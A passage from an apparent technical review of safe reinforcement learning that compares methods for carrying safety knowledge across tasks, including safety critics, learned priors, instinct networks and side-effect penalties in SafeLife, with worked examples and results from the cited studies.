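The third problem uses a five-fingered hand with 24 movable joints. The hand first learns to rotate a cube by a quarter turn and then has to rotate it by an extra eighth. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but ordinary SAC rotated it better. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the safe policy as overly cautious. A larger rotation probably requires looser grips that come closer to dropping the cube, and a mask that blocks those grips prevents the hand from completing the rotation.

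They also used the lava map to test whether the threshold controls how much risk the agent takes. With a threshold of 0.05, the agent took the long way round the pits, and with 0.2 it went straight between them despite the noise. The behaviour was consistent across several trials, so an owner can use the threshold to set how much risk the agent takes for a shorter route. But the cube results suggest that a threshold chosen on an easy task can be too strict for a harder one, and the owner would learn this only after the transfer.

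### The theorem and its four assumptions

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, every policy the agent uses while learning the new task has a discounted probability of failure below the threshold. The guarantee is attractive because it covers the learning period, when most accidents happen.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that a masked policy had a failure probability at or above the threshold. It must then at some point have taken an action whose true score was at least that high. But by assumption the critic gives the true score, and the mask gives every such action a probability of zero, so the policy could not have taken it. The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions, which the paper makes for the analysis but states that it does not make in the experiments.

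| Assumption | In plain words | How a new task can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate critic | After pre-training, the critic gives the true chance of failure for every state and action it has experienced. | A more slippery floor changes the true chance, while the old score stays the same. |
| No small risks | An action either cannot cause failure on the next step or does so with a probability above the threshold. | Faster walking adds a small chance of slipping to many steps. |
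| Coverage | The pre-training data include the states and actions that the agent meets in the new task. | The new task leads the agent to places, speeds or movements that it never tried. |
| A way out | Every safe state has some action that can lead to another safe state. | A fast robot may still be upright but already unable to stop itself falling. |

*Coverage* is the assumption that a new task is most likely to break. A Minitaur walking at 0.4 metres per second will swing its legs faster and tilt its body further than it usually did at 0.3. The critic still scores these situations, and the scores look no different from those based on thousands of recorded falls. The mask will allow an action that leads to a fall if the score is too low, or block a useful action if it is too high. The accuracy assumption does not help here, since it applies only to states and actions that the critic was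 trained on.

The paper's condition that the agent has a way out is also too weak for the guarantee. It requires only an action with some chance of reaching another safe state, but the guarantee holds only if each state has an action that passes the mask. An action that saves the robot 1% of the time would meet the paper's condition, but if the alternative were an immediate fall, an accurate critic would score it far above the threshold. If no action passes, the agent takes the least bad option and the theorem no longer applies.

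The Minitaur's fall rate of 5% was below the default threshold of 10%. This is consistent with the theorem but does not confirm it, because the experiment did not test whether the theorem's assumptions held.

### A new goal in much the same world

In the formal problem, the two tasks can differ in their rewards, their starting states and the way actions change the state, but they must share the same possible states, actions and failure label. In the main experiments with the Minitaur and the hand, the second task is mostly a harder version of the first. The robot walks faster on the same legs, and the hand turns the same cube further. Failure still means falling over or dropping the cube.

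Srinivasan and colleagues also ran a variant in which the friction of the Minitaur's feet rises by 25% during fine-tuning, and a test that randomises friction and the masses of the body and legs. They report that the method worked in both. These physical changes are small, and the robot receives the same measurements of its own body throughout. Neither experiment includes a change like the switch from walls to poles that caused the Point robot to fail in the hallway.

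The experiments are therefore good evidence that a critic can protect an agent while it pursues a harder goal in familiar surroundings, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in a new environment. The warehouse equivalent of these experiments would be asking the robot to move the same boxes faster. If the robot instead moves to the workbench and picks up a nail gun, it can take actions the critic has never scored and injure people in a way the old failure label may not cover. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of dropping a box would not help predict those injuries.

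### Infants who crawl and then walk

Srinivasan and colleagues compare their method to how children learn. A child falls many times in fairly safe surroundings while learning to stand, walk and run, and adapts these skills to a growing body and unfamiliar places without often being badly hurt. Studies of infants support the idea that early falls do little harm, but they complicate the idea that the skills transfer.

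*Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports from earlier observations that infants learning to walk fall about 17 times an hour. They rarely cry, and they return to play within two seconds. Because they are short, light and slow, a fall involves 18 times less energy than it would at adult size and walking speed. Such frequent falls with mild consequences are close to what SQRL requires of a pre-training environment.

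Ossmy and colleagues then tested whether it helps that falls have such minor consequences. They trained a simulated two-legged robot on paths that real infants had walked, with penalties for falling that ranged from zero to 100 times the standard penalty. Across 12,500 simulations, the robot walked farthest and best with no penalty, and the benefit of low penalties was even greater on paths it had not practised. The result supports letting an agent fail freely while it acquires a skill. But the study measured how well the robot walked, not how well it learned to avoid danger. The infants did not avoid the objects or places involved in their falls either, so it is unclear whether those falls taught them caution. Unlike a fall penalty, SQRL's failure label trains the critic without reducing the reward, although a fall still ends the episode.

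Evidence on transfer comes from *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016), which tested 30 infants at drops adjustable from 0 to 90 centimetres, with an experimenter ready to catch anyone who fell. Twelve-month-olds who were experienced crawlers generally avoided drops that were too high for them, but twelve-month-olds who had recently started walking tried to walk over impossibly high drops and fell. The new walkers had crawled for about 3.5 months and the crawlers for 4.3 months, a difference that was not statistically significant. Karasik and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Kretch and Adolph, in which new walkers stepped off a 90-centimetre drop, taller than they were, on half of the trials.

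These children were familiar with the edge but new to approaching it on two feet. Coverage in SQRL likewise concerns combinations of states and actions, so a critic trained on a crawling robot at every edge in a building could still have no reliable score for walking towards one. The study compared different infants rather than following the same ones from crawling to walking, so it cannot show that a particular child lost its caution. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* reports a consistent finding, that wariness of heights is absent when infants first crawl and seems to develop with experience of moving around. Infants apparently have to learn about a drop again when they change how they move, and they do so with an adult close by.

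### What to do about unfamiliar inputs

Srinivasan and colleagues left the handling of unfamiliar inputs to future work. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), developed at the same time, offers one way to handle them, using a critic that deliberately overestimates the chance of failure. Training raises the failure scores of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers those of actions in the recorded data. The two adjustments roughly cancel for an action that is common in both, but an action that the policy proposes and the data lack keeps a raised score, so the agent tends to avoid it. The method also limits how much the policy can change in one update, which keeps its behaviour close to what the critic learned from.

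In five simulated tasks, this reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Some failures remained even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The agents learned each task without first transferring a critic from another, so the results concern safe learning in general rather than transfer. The added pessimism applies to unusual actions in states from the recorded data. A robot at a new workbench would also need caution in states missing from the data, which the method does not directly provide. Extending the pessimism to every unfamiliar state would make the robot too cautious, perhaps to the point of not moving, because almost everything at the workbench is unfamiliar.

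Another approach is to switch to a second policy when the critic's score for a proposed action is too high. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains the critic with the same recursive equation, using data collected beforehand that contain examples of failure. These data can include unsafe behaviour from other tasks in the same environment. The second policy, called the *recovery policy*, learns only to reduce the critic's score. It can choose actions that the task policy would not propose, which makes a safe action easier to find. The method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as many on a real robot. The critic keeps learning during the new task, so its coverage grows. However, the recovery policy relies on the same critic, so a badly wrong score could lead it to choose an unsafe action.

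*MESA* (2021) addresses coverage more directly. It trains a critic on several environments so that the critic can adapt quickly, then adapts it with recorded data from the new environment before the agent starts learning there. Obtaining that data is difficult if failures in the new environment injure people.

Newer methods try to detect when a critic faces situations unlike those it was trained on. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses disagreement among several critics to decide whether to deploy a policy. *SEVI* (2026) uses the safety critic's internal features to measure how far a new situation lies from the training data. In a task with a USB cable, familiar runs had an average distance of about 1.2, while runs with distracting objects or different cables had distances above 8.5, a gap large enough to trigger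 an alarm. However, the test kept the task and the definition of safety fixed, and the thresholds for switching to a recovery behaviour were specific to each task. A large distance also shows only that the critic's score is less trustworthy, not whether the unfamiliar cable is dangerous.

Changes in physics cause a different problem, because a familiar state can become dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares a critic that scores states with one that scores a state and an action together, as SQRL does. The state-only critic needs a separate model to predict where an action will lead, and when that model is wrong, the critic evaluates the wrong state. The state-action critic performed clearly better under disturbances and changes of environment. This supports SQRL's choice of inputs, but a state-action critic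 still learns the effects of actions from its training data, and those effects can change.

*CrossSafe* (2026) goes beyond SQRL's setting by applying one learned safety filter to five tasks and five robot bodies, and testing it on bodies left out of training. The filter reduced the rate of unsafe outcomes in 19 of 25 combinations of task and unseen body, compared with 21 of 25 for bodies it had trained on. For the Franka-Panda, the only robot whose arms have seven joints instead of six, the average rate fell only from 66.0% to 60.4%. Including that robot in training lowered the rate only to 57.1%, so the change of body accounts for little of the remaining danger. On another robot that was included in training, the rate fell from 66.4% to 13.3%.

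Because the results are so uneven, a safety test on the old robot cannot replace one on the new robot. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, examines which parts of a safety claim remain valid when developers reuse a policy or a safety component on another platform. It recommends stating explicitly what developers must retest whenever the robot, its sensors, actions, data or policy changes.

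Continued training could extend a critic's coverage, but pre-training may also make later learning harder. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) tested this with a critic that estimates success at a task rather than the risk of failure. After pre-training on 64 tasks, the critic gave a robot a substantially higher success rate on unseen scenes and objects than a new critic did. The new critic caught up within one round of further training and did better from then on. The paper suggests that the pre-trained network may have lost some of its ability to learn. If the same is true of safety critics, reusing one could still be worthwhile, because a robot is most likely to hurt someone during its first attempts at a task. The robot's owner might do best to start with the old critic and replace it once a new one has enough data.

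## Avoidance learned from several earlier tasks

SQRL's safety critic learns from a label that marks each fall as a failure. An agent that has already solved several tasks can also learn what to avoid from those tasks. If driving at a certain rack was a bad move in all of the warehouse robot's earlier jobs, the robot can expect the same in its next job there, even if nobody has labelled the rack as a hazard. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) uses this inference to build a *prior* over actions, which is a learned score for every action in every state.

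The method assumes that the tasks share the same states, actions and physics, and differ only in reward. It also assumes that the agent has solved the earlier tasks almost perfectly.

### How solved tasks reveal bad actions

For each solved task $i$, the agent has a function $Q_i(s,a)$. It gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. High values are good here, whereas a high score from the safety critic meant danger. The first step is to measure how much worse an action is than the best one available:

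$$w_i(s,a)=\left|\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')}{\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')}\right|.$$

The best action gets 0, and an action that forfeits half of the achievable value gets 0.5.

The agent then compares the $N$ tasks. It converts the values of $w_i$ into shares, $p_i=e^{w_i}/\sum_j e^{w_j}$, and computes how evenly the shares are spread:

$$H=-\frac{\sum_i p_i\log p_i}{\log N}.$$

This number is 1 if the action is equally bad for every task and falls towards 0 if one task stands out. The agent flags the action if $H$ multiplied by the average of the $w_i$ exceeds a threshold $t$.

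The method then gives each flagged action a substitute reward computed from the old value functions. In a solved task, the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. Subtracting that discounted value leaves the reward, $Q_i(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$. The substitute is the average of these rewards over the tasks, weighted by $p_i$ and clipped to $[-1, 1]$. All other actions receive 0. Ordinary Q-learning with these substitute rewards produces the prior, $Q_P$. The agent can learn the prior from the steps it is already taking in another task, so no extra trials are needed.

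While learning a new task, the agent sometimes tries a random action to look for a better one, and the prior influences which action it tries. If the action it draws has a score in $Q_P$ below the average for that state, then with probability $\rho$ the agent draws again until it finds an action that is at least average. Karimpanal and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.95 in their grid experiments. In the other 5% of cases the agent keeps its first draw, so every action remains possible, which Q-learning needs to find the best policy eventually.

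### A harmless turn that the prior blocks

An action can be bad for every earlier task without being dangerous. For example, the warehouse robot might stand at a junction where it can go left or right. In its three earlier jobs, it delivered boxes to shelves two, three and four squares to the right. As in the first experiment by Karimpanal and colleagues, the reward is −0.1 for an ordinary step and 1 for arrival, and the discount factor is 0.95. The square on the left is safe, but a robot that goes there has to come back before it can make any of these deliveries.

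| Earlier task | Value of going right | Value of going left | $w$ for going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf two squares away | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Shelf three squares away | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Shelf four squares away | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

The average is 0.38 and $H$ is almost exactly 1. The result exceeds that experiment's threshold of 0.35, so the agent flags the left turn. The left turn's substitute reward is −0.1, the usual penalty for a step, while going right gets 0. If the agent can avoid flagged actions from then on, these rewards are also the actions' scores in $Q_P$. The average score is −0.05, and the left turn's score is below it.

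The robot's next job is to reach a packing table one square to the left. Going left is now worth 1 and going right only 0.71. A robot exploring at random would go left half the time, but a robot using the prior goes left in only one exploratory step out of 40.

Driving into a rack would have had a substitute reward of −1, ten times as bad as the wasted step. $Q_P$ reflects this difference, but the veto blocks any action with a below-average score, no matter how far below, so with two actions it blocks a detour just as it would a crash. With more actions, a crash can lower the average enough for the detour to be allowed.

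More tasks help only if they are varied. Ten more shelves on the right would leave the left turn flagged. If the third shelf had been on the left, the result would have dropped to about 0.23 and the robot could have explored freely. But the requirement that tasks agree is weak. An action with $w$ values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.56, which exceeds the threshold, even though it was the best possible action in one of the three tasks.

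The method can also miss real hazards. With these rewards, the value of the best action is close to zero about nine steps from a goal, because the step penalties cancel the reward for reaching it. Dividing by this value gives a collision a $w$ of about 100 for that task. That task then accounts for almost all of the total across tasks, so $H$ drops to nearly 0 and the agent does not flag the collision, even if it was bad for every task.

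### How much the veto helps

Karimpanal and colleagues derive how far the prior reduces unsafe exploration. In a state with $|A|$ actions, $U$ of them unsafe, the chance of an unsafe exploratory action with the prior, divided by the chance without it, is

$$1-\frac{\rho\,(|A|\,C-U)}{|A|-U},$$

where $C$ is the probability that the prior recognises an unsafe action as unsafe. With four actions, one of them unsafe, a perfect prior cuts the chance to 5% of what it was. If $C$ is 0.9, the chance is about 18% of what it was, and if $C$ is 0.25, the prior achieves nothing.

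However, the theorem defines an unsafe action as one that scores below average in a perfectly learned prior. The left turn at the junction is unsafe by that definition. The result therefore describes how reliably the agent avoids actions that were unhelpful in earlier tasks. Readers can infer little from it about injuries unless those actions are also the ones that cause injury.

They coincided fairly well in the first experiment. On a map of 21 by 24 squares, an agent learned to reach four goals and then had to find a fifth. Most of the actions it flagged were moves into obstacles. With the prior, it earned more reward and hit fewer obstacles than the same algorithm without one, especially early in training. A rival method that started from a known safe policy did slightly better at first but hardly improved afterwards.

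The second experiment used Island Navigation, a small game in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. A prior learned from four earlier tasks led to fewer steps in the water and faster learning. The third experiment used the Safety Gym Point robot with 12 hazards and three earlier tasks. The prior again improved both reward and safety. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier was much safer than the agent with the prior but learned the task poorly. It receives a cost signal for each violation, which the prior does not use. The Safety Gym comparison is based on only three training runs.

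### Old scores on a new map

In the first experiment, the agent knows only its coordinates, so its prior can record that moving up from a certain square is bad, but not what a wall looks like. Karimpanal and colleagues tested the effect of changing the map. In three new versions they added or removed obstacles, and in a fourth they shifted most obstacles two squares up and two to the right.

Karimpanal and colleagues used the old prior as a starting point for learning a new one and measured its initial prediction error. This error was much smaller than a blank prior's on the first three maps, but slightly larger on the shifted map. The walls there had kept their shapes, so a person would have recognised them, but the prior's scores were tied to squares that were now empty. They conclude that the prior transfers to some extent but not in general. They did not report how often an agent with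 the old prior would have crashed on the new maps, which an owner would most want to know.

### Agents too safe to finish

Karimpanal and colleagues expected that wrongly blocked actions would only slow learning. In a 2025 experiment, however, the prior kept agents safe but left them unable to finish their tasks. The experiment used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent typically earns a reward only when it completes the task.

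The junction example suggests why. If the goal lies behind three turns like that one, random exploration takes all three with a probability of 1 in 8 without the prior and 1 in 64,000 with it. An agent rewarded for each step in the right direction could still learn to choose those turns deliberately, because the veto applies only to exploration. If the only reward is at the goal, the agent has nothing to learn from until it gets there.

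The 2025 work addresses this by changing how the agent represents its surroundings. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers, produces a code for each state. *Contrastive learning* then pulls the codes of similar states together and pushes those of safe and unsafe states apart. The agent uses the code to judge whether it is in a dangerous place and, if it is, consults a critic built on the earlier prior. This should let it move freely in open areas. However, the agent again needs examples of safe and unsafe states, a requirement the original method was meant to avoid.

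In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) address excessive caution differently, using an agent that starts with a complete policy, safe but mediocre, learned in a simulator or from recorded data. The agent uses a model of the environment to explore optimistically and falls back on the cautious policy only when necessary. They prove that this keeps the agent safe throughout learning and that it eventually finds an optimal policy.

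### Pruning only what cannot help

The left turn at the junction was a problem because the agent judged it bad before knowing the next goal. *On Mechanisms for Transfer using Landmark Value Functions* (Denis, 2019) describes an agent that takes the new goal into account. It first learns the shortest routes to a set of landmarks, spread widely enough that every place is near one of them. When it receives a new goal, it rules out only actions that cannot be on a shortest route to that goal.

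Suppose the robot can reach the new goal and then continue to a nearby landmark in at most 20 steps total. If a left turn makes the trip to that landmark at least 30 steps long, the turn cannot be part of the best route to the goal, because otherwise the robot could turn left, reach the goal and continue to the landmark within 20 steps. If the agent's distance estimates are correct, this test never rules out a turn that is on the best route.

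Denis tested the idea on a windy cliff path. An ordinary Q-learning agent spent about 22,750 steps on the cliff during 1,000 attempts. Ruling out actions cut this number by 45%. Going to the landmark nearest the goal and exploring only around it cut it by 94%, and combining the two methods cut it by 99%.

The pruning, which Denis interprets as a sense of safety, protects the agent only from delays. An agent on this cliff has a 95% chance of staying stuck at each step, so the cliff is a very slow route. The pruning would keep a shortcut that injured a worker but saved ten steps. The landmarks in this experiment also included every cliff square, so an agent learning the routes by trial and error would first have had to visit the cliff repeatedly.

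### Survival learned separately from the task

A forerunner of these methods separates harm from inefficiency at the source. Van Molle, Verbelen and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled Learning of Environment Characteristics for Safe Exploration*, were thinking of warehouse drones, which their owner would not want to crash again each time their job changed. They split the value of an action into two parts,

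$$Q(s,a)=Q_{\varepsilon}(s,a)+Q_i(s,a).$$

The agent learns the survival function $Q_{\varepsilon}$ from the environment's penalties and $Q_i$ from the rewards of task $i$. When the task changes, it keeps $Q_{\varepsilon}$ and learns only a new $Q_i$, exploring only actions that $Q_{\varepsilon}$ rates as safe. In a world like the junction example, a step to the left would carry no environmental penalty, so the agent could take it.

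They tested this on an 11 by 11 grid. The agent had to collect items of one colour in the first task and another colour in the second, and hitting an obstacle ended the episode. An agent that started the second task from scratch failed to learn it in 60,000 episodes. One that reused its whole network learned about as fast as the decoupled agent, but the decoupled agent survived longer and so collected more. The obstacles changed position in every episode and the agent saw the grid as an image, so its caution could not depend on coordinates, whereas the later prior did.

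Someone still has to decide which rewards belong to the environment. Van Molle and colleagues suggest treating penalties as environmental and positive rewards as part of the task. This works for a penalty for falling off a cliff, but it would also class a fine for late delivery as environmental, even though the fine has nothing to do with survival. If the agent learns the two functions separately, their sum is only approximately correct. The survival estimate is then based on the agent later taking the safest actions, while the task estimate is based on it taking the actions that bring the most task reward, and the agent cannot always do both.

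### An instinct that evolves

*Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020) draws on innate behaviour in animals. Rats, for example, avoid a compound in the urine of carnivores without having learned to. The agent has a policy network that learns during its lifetime and a separate instinct network that also acts but changes only between generations.

A genetic algorithm keeps the best 10% of 480 agents and copies them with small random changes. Each agent attempts four tasks in a flat area with four forbidden zones, and the goal is in a different corner for each task. The agent can sense the zones but not the goal, so it must find the goal from its rewards. Reinforcement learning updates the agent's policy during each task, and the policy then returns to its inherited weights. The agent's fitness depends on how close it gets to the goals and how often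 it enters a forbidden zone, including while it explores.

Grbic and Risi then compared the evolved agent with other agents and with damaged versions of it. The distance score is always negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Agent | Average violations | Average distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
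| Ordinary reinforcement learning from random weights | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| Evolved agent with its instinct removed | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Evolved agent with its policy randomised | 33.4 | −13.7 |

Evolution alone kept agents out of the zones. Agents with an instinct also reached the goals, because they could explore near a zone without entering it. Without an instinct, scores varied greatly between runs, so some agents did well and others presumably stayed away from the goals as well as the zones.

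The two damaged agents are more informative about transfer. Grbic and Risi write that the instinct alone can steer a random policy away from hazards, but the agent with this combination still had 33.4 violations, nearly half as many as an agent with no protection. The evolved policy without the instinct had only 8.6. Much of the caution was therefore in the evolved policy, and the instinct worked well only when paired with it. The agents also faced the same four goals in testing as during evolution, so this experiment does not show that the instinct would help with a new goal.

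### An instinct for a policy it has never met

*Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, their paper of 2021, replaces evolution with a shorter procedure and gives the instinct an additional input. It now receives the action that the policy is about to take, so it can respond to a policy it did not train with. It produces its own action $a^I$ and a number $m$ between 0 and 1. The robot carries out a mixture of this action and the policy's action $a^P$:

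$$a=m\,a^P+(1-m)\,a^I.$$

When $m$ is 1, the policy has full control, and when it is 0, the instinct does. Unlike SQRL's mask, the instinct can turn the robot in a direction the policy never suggested.

Training has two phases. A helper policy first learns to reach goals in a Safety Gym environment without hazards. Grbic and Risi then freeze it and add 24 hazard zones. The helper drives straight through them, which gives the instinct plenty of collisions to learn from. The instinct's reward at each step is

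$$(1-100\,h)\;m\;r\times 15,$$

where $r$ is the progress towards the goal and $h$ is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere. In safe areas, the instinct earns more by leaving the policy in control. In a hazard, the reward for progress turns into a penalty 99 times as large.

As printed, the formula unintentionally gives the robot a large positive reward for moving away from the goal while inside a hazard, because $r is then negative and is multiplied by another negative number. This probably did little harm because the helper policy nearly always headed for the goal. An instinct trained alongside a policy that did so less consistently could learn to stay in hazards.

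After pre-training, the instinct stays fixed and protects a new policy with random weights while it learns a different task. In one test, the robot must press the correct one of four buttons among eight randomly placed hazards. In the other, it must cross a block of 20 hazards to push a box to a goal. Grbic and Risi compared this agent with a policy that learned from scratch and with one that had practised the first task with hazards but had no instinct. They also made the transfer harder by giving goals and correct buttons separate sensors. In the original Safety Gym, the same sensor detects both, so a policy that seeks one would automatically seek the other.

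The agent with an instinct had a median of 608 collisions across ten runs of training on the button task. Each run lasted about 64,500 episodes, so the agent collided roughly once per hundred episodes. In the original Safety Gym button task, unconstrained algorithms average about 200 collisions per episode and constrained ones about 25. The comparison is rough because Grbic and Risi altered the task and did not run a constrained algorithm on their version. Both of their baselines had many more collisions than the agent with an instinct. In the box task, the instinct prevented almost all collisions, while both baselines had large spikes in collisions early in training.

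With this protection, the agent moved more carefully and earned slightly less on the button task, while its median reward on the box task was similar to the baselines'. However, the collision counts leave out pre-training, in which the instinct learned by letting the helper run into hazards. As in the hallway, the harm still occurs, but in a simulator.

### Hazards that stay the same

Both instinct papers assume that the set of hazardous states is the same in every task. The later one adds that hazards must look the same to the agent's sensors. The hazard zones changed position between tasks, so the instinct had learned more than their locations. But Safety Gym's separate hazard sensor worked the same way in every task, so the instinct could succeed by learning to turn away whenever that sensor gave a high reading. If a nail gun were added to the workbench, the sensor would not detect it,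 and the instinct would not override the policy.

The IT University of Copenhagen's *Safety and Life-long Reinforcement Learning* project includes both papers, but neither follows one agent through a long series of tasks. In the 2021 experiments, each instinct learned from a single task, which was enough because the environment provided a signal indicating which states were hazardous. The prior of Karimpanal and colleagues had no such signal, so it had to be learned by comparing several tasks.

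Even when the hazards stay fixed, the safe way to act may differ more between tasks than these methods allow for. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate either a teacher that avoided risks or one that ignored them. In tests that included flying a simulated quadcopter to different places, the networks copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but copied the safe teacher considerably less well on new ones. They also prove, for a simple class of control problems, that a small change in the task can require a larger change in behaviour when the controller must also withstand disturbances. Their networks had to learn the task and the caution together. An instinct has to learn only the caution, which may be easier, but it must still find a safe action for whatever the new policy proposes.

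## Avoiding side effects without a list of hazards

The instinct networks needed a signal that marked every hazardous state, and nobody can supply one for everything a robot might damage. The owner of the warehouse robot may remember to penalise hitting people but forget to penalise smudging the wet paint on the floor or blocking a fire exit with a box. A *side effect* is a change like these that the task does not require and the reward does not penalise.

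Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for treating the environment properly in any task. The environment part is harder to write because it has to cover everything that could go wrong. The shortcut they describe is to have the agent change as little as possible, which should avoid much of the damage because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If an agent could learn this restraint once, it could apply it to new tasks without a new list of hazards.

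### Fragile patterns on a grid

SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced in *SafeLife 1.0*, is a grid world that tests for this restraint. It follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell is alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. A small disturbance can therefore spread well beyond where it began.

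The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. In *append* tasks, it earns three points for each living cell it adds to the blue squares. In *prune* tasks, it earns one point for each red cell it removes. In *navigation* tasks, it only has to reach the exit. Many levels also contain green patterns, which are worth no points and break easily. Some levels contain *spawners*, which produce yellow cells at random, so the world keeps changing even if the agent does nothing.

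To measure side effects, the simulator runs for 1,000 more steps after the agent has finished and records the average number of green cells on each square. It then compares these averages with those from a run in which the agent never acted. The score is the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest total penalty for rearranging one set of averages into the other. The penalty for moving a cell by $d$ squares is $\tanh(d/5)$, which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, and the penalty for a destroyed cell is 1. Because the score uses averages, random flickering adds little to it.

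Wainwright and Eckersley insist that developers should use this measure only for testing. Training an agent with a penalty for disturbing green cells would give it a list of hazards, with green cells as the only entry.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO, the standard algorithm from the Safety Gym experiments, without a safety incentive. On prune levels without spawners, these agents achieved 76% of the possible performance and caused 27% of the possible damage to green patterns. They then added a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. At the highest penalty setting, damage fell to 10%, but performance fell to 53%.

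The penalty did much worse on prune levels with spawners. A low penalty raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 9% to 91% of the maximum, because the agent destroyed the spawners to keep the grid in its starting state. An agent that tries to prevent all change may do more damage than one that ignores side effects.

### A second agent that learns restraint

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* separates restraint from the task by training two agents. The *safe agent* receives no reward for appending or pruning. Its reward comes only from a signal that SafeLife can provide at every step, indicating how much the agent has disturbed the grid. The *task agent* learns the task as usual, but its training loss includes an extra term:

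$$\mathcal{F}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\beta\,D\bigl(\pi_\theta,\pi_\psi\bigr).$$

Here $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the weights of the task agent and the safe agent, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary PPO loss, and $D$ measures how far apart the two agents' action probabilities are. The number $\beta$ sets how much this distance matters. The SARL experiments tried two distances, one of which is the Jensen–Shannon distance. For probabilities $p$ and $q$ with average $m=(p+q)/2$, it is

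$$D(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{m(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{m(a)}.$$

Suppose the agent is next to a green pattern and has to remove a red cell on the other side. To keep the arithmetic short, assume it can only step into the pattern, step around it, or stay still. The safe agent never steps into the pattern and is indifferent between the other two actions, so its probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The table compares three possible task agents with the safe agent, using $\beta = 0.01$, as in the experiments.

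| Task agent | Into the pattern | Around it | Stay still | Distance | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually cuts through | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.0042 |
| Usually goes around | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.0012 |
| Usually waits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.0012 |

Cutting through adds 0.003 more to the loss than going around. Waiting adds no more than going around, so the safe agent gives the task agent no incentive to complete its task. That incentive has to come from the task reward, which favours going around over waiting.

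The Jensen–Shannon distance can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so the added loss in any state is at most 0.007. A large enough task reward can therefore outweigh the safe agent's influence. The safe agent also affects only what the task agent learns, so the task agent can still do damage during training. An instinct network, by contrast, can override the policy while the robot is moving.

### The safe agent on tasks it never practised

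The SARL experiments trained safe agents on static prune and append levels, where nothing changed unless the agent changed it. They then froze these agents and used them to train task agents on other tasks. For dynamic levels, which also changed by themselves, the safe agent came from the other task, so one trained on static prune levels guided an agent on dynamic append levels, and vice versa. The comparison method subtracted SafeLife's per-step penalty directly from the reward.

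On the still levels, task agents with a reused safe agent did about as well as those whose safe agent trained alongside them. They also matched or beat the comparison method on task performance and time to finish a level. On the changing prune levels, the comparison agent caused little damage but failed to learn the task, while all the SARL agents learned it. On the changing append levels, the reused safe agents did about as well as the comparison method, but task agents finished faster and performed slightly better with safe agents trained on those levels.

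SARL probably does better on the changing prune levels because it keeps the side-effect signal separate from the task reward. When the reward includes a side-effect penalty, random changes in the grid can add to that penalty and outweigh the points for removing red cells.

These results support reuse across tasks, but it's hard to tell how much protection the reused agents gave because the experiments did not include a task agent trained with no safety term. The reused safe agents had a $\beta$ of only 0.005, and a penalty that small may have had little effect. The experiments also used the 100 test levels to choose the best version of each agent, which makes all the scores look somewhat better than they should.

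The safe agent still relied on a programmed signal. The signal covered change in general, so nobody had to list the fragile patterns, but the simulator had to report disturbances at every step. A warehouse has no such built-in signal. SARL's advantage is that the safe agent needs the signal only during its own training.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) restrains an agent without a disturbance signal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed it in *Conservative Agency*. The method relies on the fact that damage usually interferes with many goals at once. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and spilled paint with every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve a range of other goals should therefore avoid breaking vases and spilling paint, even if nobody has mentioned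 either.

The designer gives the agent a set $\mathcal{R}$ of *auxiliary goals*, each with its own reward function. For each goal $i$, the agent learns the discounted value $Q_i(s,a)$ of every action. The agent then trains on the task reward minus a penalty:

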